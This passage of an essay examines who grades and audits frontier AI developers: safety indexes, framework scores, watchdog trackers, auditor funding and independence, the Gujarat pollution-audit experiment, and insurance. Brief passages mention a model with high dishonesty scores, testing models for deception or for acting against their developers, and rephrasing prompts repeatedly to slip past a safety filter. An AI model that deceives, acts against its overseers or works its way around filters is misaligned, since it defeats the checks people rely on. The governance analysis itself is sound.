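In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The letters can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the previous edition (2025) to 2.28, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3.

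xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, in an edition for which it also failed to return the survey. Some of the fall may reflect how much it disclosed rather than what it did. The Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the two editions are not exactly comparable.

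### Marks for a written promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, relied less on each reviewer's judgment. It graded twelve companies only on their safety frameworks, not on research papers or the technical documents that accompany new models. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups.

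Scores for each criterion range from 0 per cent for a framework that does not mention it to 100 per cent for one that fulfils it to the highest standard. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked the results for consistency. For each of the 780 scores (12 companies times 65 criteria), the study includes the passages it is based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

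Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. Their abstract puts this at 51 per cent and their results section at 54, because the study gives two figures for one of the four groups, 28 and 39 per cent, and averaging each with the other three groups produces the two totals. Outsiders can trace this minor error because the researchers showed their working. The Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, which would make a similar mistake much harder to find.

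One of the 65 criteria concerns external review. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received the highest mark for promising yearly external audits.

| Developer | External review, Stelling and colleagues | Whole framework, same study | Safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | 24% | Not covered |
| Anthropic | 75% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 50% | 33% | C+ |
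| Google DeepMind | 10% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 10% | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 10% | 16% | D |

SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses in a footnote. G42 may well deserve its mark, since a yearly audit is a firm promise and readers can check the wording. But it would have been better for someone who had no part in writing the framework to score it.

The percentages describe the frameworks of 2025. Anthropic's marks, for instance, are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Institute, whose own July grades use SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The Institute grades each framework as a whole, with no separate mark for external review. But it advised Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up auditing mechanisms, which suggests that the low scorers still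 fell short on external review.

Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July, although in between the company dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The reviewers noticed the change, and the Institute recommended reversing it. The reviewers presumably gave Anthropic credit for other things, such as its promise of outside reviews. But someone who saw only the two grades would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger in every respect.

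### Trackers of late and broken promises

Other watchdogs track whether companies keep particular promises. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

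The group also runs a tracker called Watchtower, which lists changes to companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the tracker's findings on xAI. In February 2025 the company published a draft framework made up largely of placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months late. It set a clear limit, under which xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was meant for writing code. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do.

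This finding is easy to check because it depends on two dates, a number and a published rule, but other entries depend on how one reads a policy. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

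### What public documents leave out

A company can score well for a promise and then break it. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50 per cent, the joint highest mark, for its policy on halting work when safeguards fall short. The mark reflects xAI's written policy, and the MASK episode shows how poor a guide that can be to what a company will do. The researchers acknowledge this and note that xAI also released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share.

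A developer can also score worse on its written framework than on its practices. Google DeepMind scored just 10 per cent for external review because its framework mentioned only the possibility of involving outside experts. But the Institute's reviewers gave it a C+, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, for risk assessment, which includes the external testing that companies actually arrange. Someone who read only the frameworks would have thought the three companies were much further apart.

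In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17 per cent, but public documents can't show whether the companies' security was poor or they sensibly withheld details that could help thieves.

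Ratings can also miss problems that companies have not yet disclosed, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. The gap lasted until April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it in August. The Institute had stopped collecting evidence in June and published its grades in July, so its reviewers ranked Anthropic first without knowing about the gap. The Institute warns that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, but that warning doesn't cover problems they haven't yet reported.

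A promise may be worth little even if the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company could score well for committing to third-party audits and then choose auditors without enough expertise or independence, which their method would not detect.

### "Who appointed you?"

A developer that gets a bad grade may ask what entitles watchdogs to judge it. This question affects each of the five premises differently.

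Under premise 1, a developer owes an account of its conduct to the people it puts at risk, but not necessarily to every group that sends a questionnaire, so Mistral did not violate a duty by ignoring the Institute's. Still, anyone can criticize a company's published policies without permission.

The objection is stronger against premise 2. The people at risk did not choose the seven reviewers and cannot dismiss them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. A panel sceptical of those concerns might have given higher grades for existential safety, the domain concerned with AI that humans can no longer control, in which no company did better than D+. The watchdogs can answer that their evidence is public and anyone may grade it again.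 This is a good answer for SaferAI, whose readers can dispute individual marks, but a weaker one for the Institute, whose readers cannot see how each reviewer weighed the evidence.

Watchdogs are usually more independent (premise 3) than hired auditors, because a company cannot threaten to withdraw a fee or access that it never provided. They do much worse on premise 4, because they cannot demand the records needed to check a company's claims. This is a reason to trust their grades less, but a company that withholds those records has little basis for complaining that the grades are unreliable.

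The Institute says it wants its grades to create "reputational pressure". A critic who only publishes arguments needs less authority than a body that issues binding verdicts, because everyone remains free to disagree with the critic. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safeguards. Readers can compare that reply with the grade and decide for themselves.

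### When a grade decides a contract

That freedom disappears if a grade has automatic effects. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business technology buyers, cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. But it also says the scores raise questions about suppliers' governance, and a busy purchasing department might well turn the scores into a rule for choosing suppliers.

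If a government agency had decided to buy only from developers with at least a C, three of the nine would have qualified in July. Google DeepMind would have been one of them, with a score of 2.01 against a minimum of 2. At most seven reviewers graded each domain, so if one of them had marked Google DeepMind a full letter lower in a single domain, its overall score would have dropped by at least 0.024 (1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6) and it would no longer have qualified. The company could not have found out which reviewer was responsible, and it would have had no way to appeal under the agency's rule.

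Mistral's complaint about open models would also need a proper hearing, because a statement to a journalist does little to make up for a lost contract. Buyers may also get the grades wrong. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated news agency story, placed DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, swapping their positions in the Index.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. Regulators might use SaferAI's scores to decide which frameworks need attention, but the scored document may not be the legally binding one. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate framework for complying with the law. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. According to Gallagher, only the compliance framework, which was much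 thinner, was legally binding. A regulator who relied on the score would have given Anthropic credit for promises that the law could not enforce.

The two systems also give companies conflicting incentives, because a rating rewards detailed promises while a fine for breaking promises makes it safer to promise little. A company can satisfy both by keeping a detailed voluntary policy alongside a minimal binding one.

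An agency could still use a watchdog's work, but the agency would have to choose the criteria itself after inviting objections, give reasons for each decision and hear appeals. The authority would then come from the agency, and the watchdog would only need to supply evidence that others could check.

### The graders' money and causes

Watchdogs that take no money from developers still have donors and causes. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. The institute's largest known gift, worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the time, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The panel's failing grade for xAI shows no sign of leniency in return for Musk's donation. A large endowment makes an organisation less dependent on pleasing its donors each year, but it also leaves fewer people able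 to correct it.

The Institute's campaigning is a more immediate concern. Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, launched in February 2026, among the Institute's other activities. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. The Institute organised that statement, so it is partly grading companies on whether they support its own campaign. One indicator out of 37 can't change a grade much, but removing it would do the Index little harm and would deprive critics of an easy complaint.

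The Institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. The Index discloses this in her biography, and people with strong views can grade fairly, but readers can't assume that the panel is neutral.

In its latest survey, the Institute asked companies to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator they use. Watchdogs could disclose the same kinds of ties to the companies they grade, and print them beside the grades. SaferAI's help with G42's framework would then appear next to G42's grade of 90 per cent, where readers would be much more likely to see it than in a footnote.

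### Whether the grades change anything

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He noted that more than half of them had answered it, after little interest at first. He has an obvious reason to think so, and a company can fill in a survey without making anything safer.

Meta is a somewhat better example of a company responding to its rating. It rose from sixth place to fourth, and the Institute credits it with a framework that explains more about how it identifies risks. But the Institute itself links the companies' fuller frameworks to legal deadlines that were approaching in Europe and the United States. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. Nobody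 has yet separated the effect of ratings on AI developers from the effect of new laws.

However, by the Institute's own account, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause while watchdogs were publicly grading them. Any embarrassment the grades caused was evidently not enough to make the companies keep their pledges.

The Midas Project had a more modest success with Google. In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think system, which scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test where the model it was supposedly based on had scored 31.1. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, so the group asked whether it had done so. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further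 evaluations and that they confirmed the system was safe to launch. Google gave this account only when asked, and the group had to take its word for the results.

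## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that works with a developer's consent can see far more than a watchdog can, but the developer may be able to stop paying it, deny it access, or hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. According to premise 3, an auditor can still be independent enough for outsiders to rely on it.

An auditor can be independent in four ways. It is financially independent if its income does not depend on what it finds. Its selection is independent if the developer can neither choose nor dismiss it. Its staff are independent if they own no shares in the developer and are not hoping for a job there. Its judgement is independent if it decides for itself what to examine, what the evidence means and what to publish.

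An auditor can be independent in some ways and not in others. For example, the Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. One of its founding members writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the Board now recruits its own members, but Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. METR takes no money from developers, but it needs a developer's consent to get inside access. A government could appoint and pay an engineer who still held shares in the company she audited.

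Outsiders care most about an auditor's judgement, but they cannot observe it directly. They can find out who pays the auditor, who appointed it and where its staff used to work, so independence rules mostly concern these facts.

### What an honest report costs

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and decides each year whether to renew the contract. An auditor that always writes clean reports has a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time, and one that writes critical reports has a 50 per cent chance. If *p* is the chance of renewal, the auditor can expect future fees of

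$2 million × (*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …) = $2 million × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

This comes to $18 million for the lenient auditor and $2 million for the critical one, so an auditor loses $16 million, or eight years' fees, by being candid.

A penalty for false reports could offset this. Suppose outsiders eventually catch one in ten of the auditors who cover up serious faults. To deter an auditor who cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed $160 million, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $160 million is as bad as a certain loss of $16 million. A firm that earns $2 million a year is unlikely to have $160 million, and no court can collect more than the firm has. If outsiders caught half of the dishonest auditors, the penalty could fall to $32 million, which would still bankrupt most small firms.

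If a public body assigns and pays the auditors without regard to their past findings, clean and critical reports bring the same future income, and the $16 million gap disappears. Even a small penalty, or ordinary professional pride, would then be enough to favour honesty.

Real auditors have consciences, and most have more than one client. Concern for its reputation can make an auditor more honest, because it may lose all its clients if others catch it lying. It can also make the auditor more lenient, because an auditor known to be strict may lose even clients it has never criticised.

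Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year. The firm as a whole would have been much better off losing Enron's fees, but the careers of the partners who handled the account depended more on that one client.

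### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different incentives make auditors more honest comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state pollution regulator.

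As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and allowed certificates to be revoked for false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

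Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 kept the old rules.

The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
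- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate got 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

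Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants that were under the old rules, and found that auditors there had been inventing results. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, while the engineers found 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. An auditor making up a number would probably choose one in this range, since a narrow pass attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

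The new rules cut false reports of this kind by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the plant was under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms signing up. But some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers'.

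The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was then 30, and many plants were far above it. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

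The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The threat was credible because the regulator had disconnected about a tenth of the plants from water or electricity in the year before the experiment.

### Why the experiment cannot say which rule worked

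The experiment tested the new rules as a package, applying all of them to every plant in the treatment group. With only 473 plants, testing each rule separately would not have produced meaningful estimates. The researchers also thought some rules would fail alone. Plants could keep shopping for lenient auditors if a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, and a plant could bribe an auditor chosen by lottery if nobody checked the auditor's readings.

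The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. But this compares two periods rather than two randomly assigned groups, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after the engineers had checked one of their plants.

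The experiment is more informative about which rules were not enough. Auditors in Gujarat already had to rotate between plants and could lose their certificates. These are two of the most common proposals for AI auditors, but neither stopped the Gujarat auditors from inventing results while the plants chose and paid them and could expect nobody to check.

How well the new rules would work for AI is less certain. An engineer can check an audit in Gujarat by measuring the same chimney again ten days later, but anyone checking an AI audit would need access to the same confidential data as the auditor. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it needed, whereas very few organisations can audit a frontier developer.

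A larger study offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply international brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the inspection. They also reported fewer when they had visited the factory before, which suggests that familiarity can make an auditor more lenient even if the fee is the same. The study did not randomly assign who paid, so factories that pay for their own inspections may differ from the rest in other ways.

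### Who pays the people who test AI

The donors METR names include the Audacious Project, which gathers large gifts for ambitious charities, as well as several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that METR's share of one funding package was about $17 million. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* recorded that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every nine hours in the third quarter.

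METR does not accept payment for its assessments. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It used to be less strict. In an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees below the level of senior decision-maker, as long as these made up less than half its funding.

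METR acknowledges in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that its free use of developers' models and its work on unreleased ones give it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial".

Other groups have made different choices. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes frontier AI auditing, said when it launched in January 2026 that it had taken donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. METR's rule is easier for an outsider to check and trust, though the people who most want outside scrutiny may work inside the companies. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, started with philanthropic grants and later worked with OpenAI on a method for training models to deceive less. The research is useful, but an evaluator that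 helps design a remedy may find it harder to report that the remedy failed.

This field is small. For example, Conrad Stosz chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and is also head of governance at Transluce, an American non-profit that builds tools for examining models. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for disclosing conflicts of interest and the conditions under which they worked. Evaluators largely regulate their own disclosures, but the standard at least lets readers ask the same questions of each one.

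The arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture is closer to Arthur Andersen's with Enron. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would place evaluators inside the company. Another part of Accenture already helps Anthropic promote its products to businesses. NPR found that neither company acknowledged the potential conflict in its press release. Accenture's evaluators may do excellent work, but a damaging report could cost their employer business unrelated to evaluation. Because Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner, its evaluation is closer to a second-party check than a third-party one.

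### People who change sides

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now examine. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, as did Miles Brundage before he founded AVERI and Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR. Former employees know where to look and which explanations to doubt. Some may be unusually critical of their old employer, and others may still have friends there.

Assessors may also own shares in the developer they audit. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave an AI company often have to wait before they can sell their stake. If an assessor held $5 million of a developer's shares and her report cut the price by 5 per cent, she would lose $250,000. Making her sell the shares first, or keeping her off that audit, would solve the problem with little burden on anyone else.

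Jobs that assessors hope to get later are harder to deal with. In her post, Barnes wrote that rapidly rising pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit. An assessor who might earn several times as much at a developer has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody ever mentions a job. The usual answer is a cooling-off period, during which assessors may not work for a company they have audited. But if METR barred its staff from every company it had assessed, that would rule out OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and many good researchers would never join. A narrower rule could cover only the companies an assessor had personally audited, and METR could pay assessors for part of the waiting period.

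### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to give METR access among the factors that would determine whether it conducted audits at all.

Developers also decide how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, was promised five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release but received four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". OpenAI also approves the staff whom assessors send to work inside the company.

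This dependence can affect what evaluators publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR stood by its conclusions, and the four competitors might not have taken part if they had expected a ranking. But a comparison would have been especially useful to a government or customer deciding which company to worry about.

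A developer that controls access can offer to renew it without paying the auditor anything. A non-profit that loses access also loses influence, interesting work and perhaps some donors. Refusing money removes only part of the $16 million gap in the fee example.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | An independent fund | Developers, jointly | The whole industry could press the fund to be lenient |
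| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified auditors | A fund, or the developer at a fixed fee | Few auditors are qualified, and some have conflicts |
| Philanthropy | The auditor offers and the developer accepts | Donors | Donors have interests too, and the developer still controls access |
| Self-governing trust | The trust | The developer, in advance | The trust eventually needs more money |
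| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | Some risks are too large or too hard to trace to insure |
| Cooling-off periods | No change | No change | Fewer good people want to become auditors |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled levy: leading developers would pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimate that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would switch to assessing a different developer after a set period.

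Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so a levy on capital spending could miss most of what it spends unless the rules also counted leases. If the levy covered the roughly $70 billion of purchases and leases that Anthropic has due within a year, the company would owe about $35 million. Developers might reduce a voluntary contribution after a harsh report, which is a reason to make the levy compulsory. Even a compulsory levy would raise more as the industry spent more, and less if an auditor's findings led to a long pause, so auditors as a group would have a small stake in the industry's growth. Basing the levy on the previous few years' spending would reduce that stake.

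Random assignment does most to stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it requires enough qualified auditors who are independent of the developer. If only three organisations can assess automated research and two of them have business ties to the developer, only one is left. Random assignment could also select an auditor with the wrong expertise, such as a biology laboratory to examine a company's computer security. For now, a public body could choose from a short list of suitable auditors and publish its reasons, then introduce random assignment when there are enough of them.

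A trust can protect an auditor for as long as the trust's money lasts. If it can safely spend 4 per cent of its capital each year, it needs $50 million to pay the $2 million auditor indefinitely. The developer could then no longer threaten to withhold payment, provided it could not take the money back or appoint the trustees. Meta's Oversight Board shows that a body funded in this way can sometimes overrule the company that pays for it. The Board's decisions about individual posts bind Meta, and it reversed Meta's removal of an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities. But its broader recommendations are not binding, and losing a dispute over one video costs a company much less than delaying a new AI model. The founding member who wrote for Just Security believes the funding has not compromised the Board's independence, but still recommends an industry-wide fund so that no single company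 is responsible for the funding.

### Could insurers do it instead?

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals in which the government licenses private auditors and the developer then selects and pays one. The article proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that wrongly approves a dangerous model may have to pay for a resulting accident, whereas an auditor has already collected its fee.

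Insurance and inspection have long been combined. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association that inspected and insured boilers, and it grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies, which now check products such as cars and medical devices. Compulsory insurance is also a powerful way to enforce rules. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. In 2012, the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off access to that insurance.

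Insurance could change the outcome in the earlier example, where a $100 million safeguard halves a 1 per cent yearly risk of a serious accident. An insurer liable for $20 billion after an accident would expect the safeguard to save it $100 million a year, so it could offer the developer a discount that covered the whole cost. With a liability of only $2 billion, the expected saving would be $10 million a year, too little to fund that discount. The effect of insurance therefore depends on how much the law makes developers pay their victims, and insurance does nothing about misuse that nobody can trace to a model.

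Insurers also have a reason to be careless about rare disasters. An insurer that ignored a 1 per cent yearly risk would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a claim. Meanwhile, it could charge less than its careful competitors and take their customers. Like the developer's shareholders, it could not lose more than it owned, so it might accept a risk of catastrophe that society would refuse. Insurers already seem reluctant to cover AI, and Anthropic has warned that some damages could be too large to insure.

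Developers could insure one another instead. A 2025 post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs proposes making AI companies share liability for each other's catastrophic failures, so that each has a financial reason to watch the rest. Many of the largest American law firms already belong to mutual insurance schemes, even though they compete for clients. Rival developers would have the expertise to assess each other and good reason to be strict. But they would also see their competitors' most valuable secrets, and they might agree on safety standards that favored existing members.

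In either arrangement, the findings would normally go only to the insurer and the developer. If the developer had to publish its premium, the public could learn something about how dangerous the insurer thinks the developer is, but not whether it has kept its promises. Insurance could give someone other than the developer a reason to want a truthful audit, but the public would still need a right to read the results.

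### Does philanthropy only move the dependence?

Donors can bias an auditor too. Suppose the $2 million a year comes from a donor who is very worried about AI and has a 90 per cent chance of renewing the grant after an alarming report, but a 50 per cent chance after a reassuring one. By the same arithmetic as before, the auditor now loses $16 million in expected funding by reporting that a company is safe.

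METR's reviews of automated research at Anthropic don't settle whether METR has a bias of this kind. Their reassuring conclusion about catastrophic risk would have suited Anthropic, whose cooperation METR needs, but disappointed a donor looking for alarming news. Their criticisms would have had the opposite effect. One would hope for such a mixture from an honest evaluator, but readers who suspect either bias can find support for their suspicion in the reviews.

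An auditor with many donors depends less on any one of them. If ten donors each gave a tenth of the money and decided separately, offending one would cost the auditor $1.6 million instead of $16 million. But donors who share advisers or worries may leave together. Funding can also be concentrated, as it is at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025 and several smaller grants. Epoch publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. METR names its main donors on its website but does not list there how much each gave.

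Some donors are also connected to developers. METR acknowledges support from Schmidt Sciences and from grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Fund's giving, led that round. An investor in a developer may still want strict evaluations (Tallinn signed a public call for a pause in AI development in 2023), but an auditor should disclose such links next to its findings, as it would a fee.

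This difficulty will probably grow. At the price Anthropic sold its shares for in November 2026, the shares its founders have pledged to give away were worth about $112 billion, and other employees have made pledges too. A small fraction of that could pay for every AI evaluator in the world many times over. METR's ban covers gifts that employees make or direct, but the wording on its donation page does not mention former employees or foundations that still hold a developer's shares. An auditor could accept such money more safely if the foundation had sold its shares in the companies under audit, promised the grant for many years in advance, and had no say in what the auditor studied.

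An auditor funded by philanthropy depends on donors for money instead of on the developer, and donors usually have less to gain from a clean report. But philanthropy cannot give an auditor a right of access. Even if METR had a hundred donors giving equal amounts and enough money for 50 years, Anthropic could still refuse to let METR's researchers in. A law could require developers to admit a suitably independent auditor they had not chosen, and the auditor would then no longer need the developer's goodwill to be let in again.

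## What an audit can establish

An auditor with secure funding and a legal right of entry still has to determine whether the developer's claims are true. According to premise 4, it can, but how far this holds depends on the claim. A developer may claim that it followed its own procedure, that its safeguards work, or that the remaining risk is acceptable, and good evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

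### Compliance, effectiveness and acceptability

An auditor checking Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for compliance would ask whether the filters ran wherever the company had promised. To check effectiveness, the auditor would ask whether they stop people who are trying to get past them. Acceptability depends on whether the chance that someone succeeds anyway is low enough to justify offering the model.

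A company can comply fully with a procedure that does not work. Suppose it promises to run safety filters on every conversation, and the filters catch 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. Someone who rephrases a request 100 times without being banned has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, if each attempt is independent). An auditor who checked only that the filters were on would correctly report that the company had kept its promise.

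A developer can carry out safety tests and still underestimate what a model can do, which makes the model look safer than it is. When Anthropic reviewed its own conduct in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

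A breach does not prove that the safeguard was needed at the time. Anthropic broke its own procedure when its filters did not run on its contractors' conversations, but the contractors may never have asked for anything dangerous.

Careful procedures probably lead to safer systems on average, but this is hard to demonstrate. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method for outsiders to check an AI system by interviewing people involved with it, from executives to users, and examining its data, models and test results. They assess the process and its outcomes separately, and do not claim to show that a good process causes good outcomes. Showing that would take long studies across many fields. They tried the method on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, neither of which is much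 like a frontier model.

People can agree on the facts about a model's risks and still disagree about whether those risks are acceptable. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would kill ten million people, or an expected 1,000 deaths a year. The model might save more lives than that by speeding up medical research. But it would save different people from those who died, and no measurement can settle whether that exchange is fair.

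### What developers let reviewers ask

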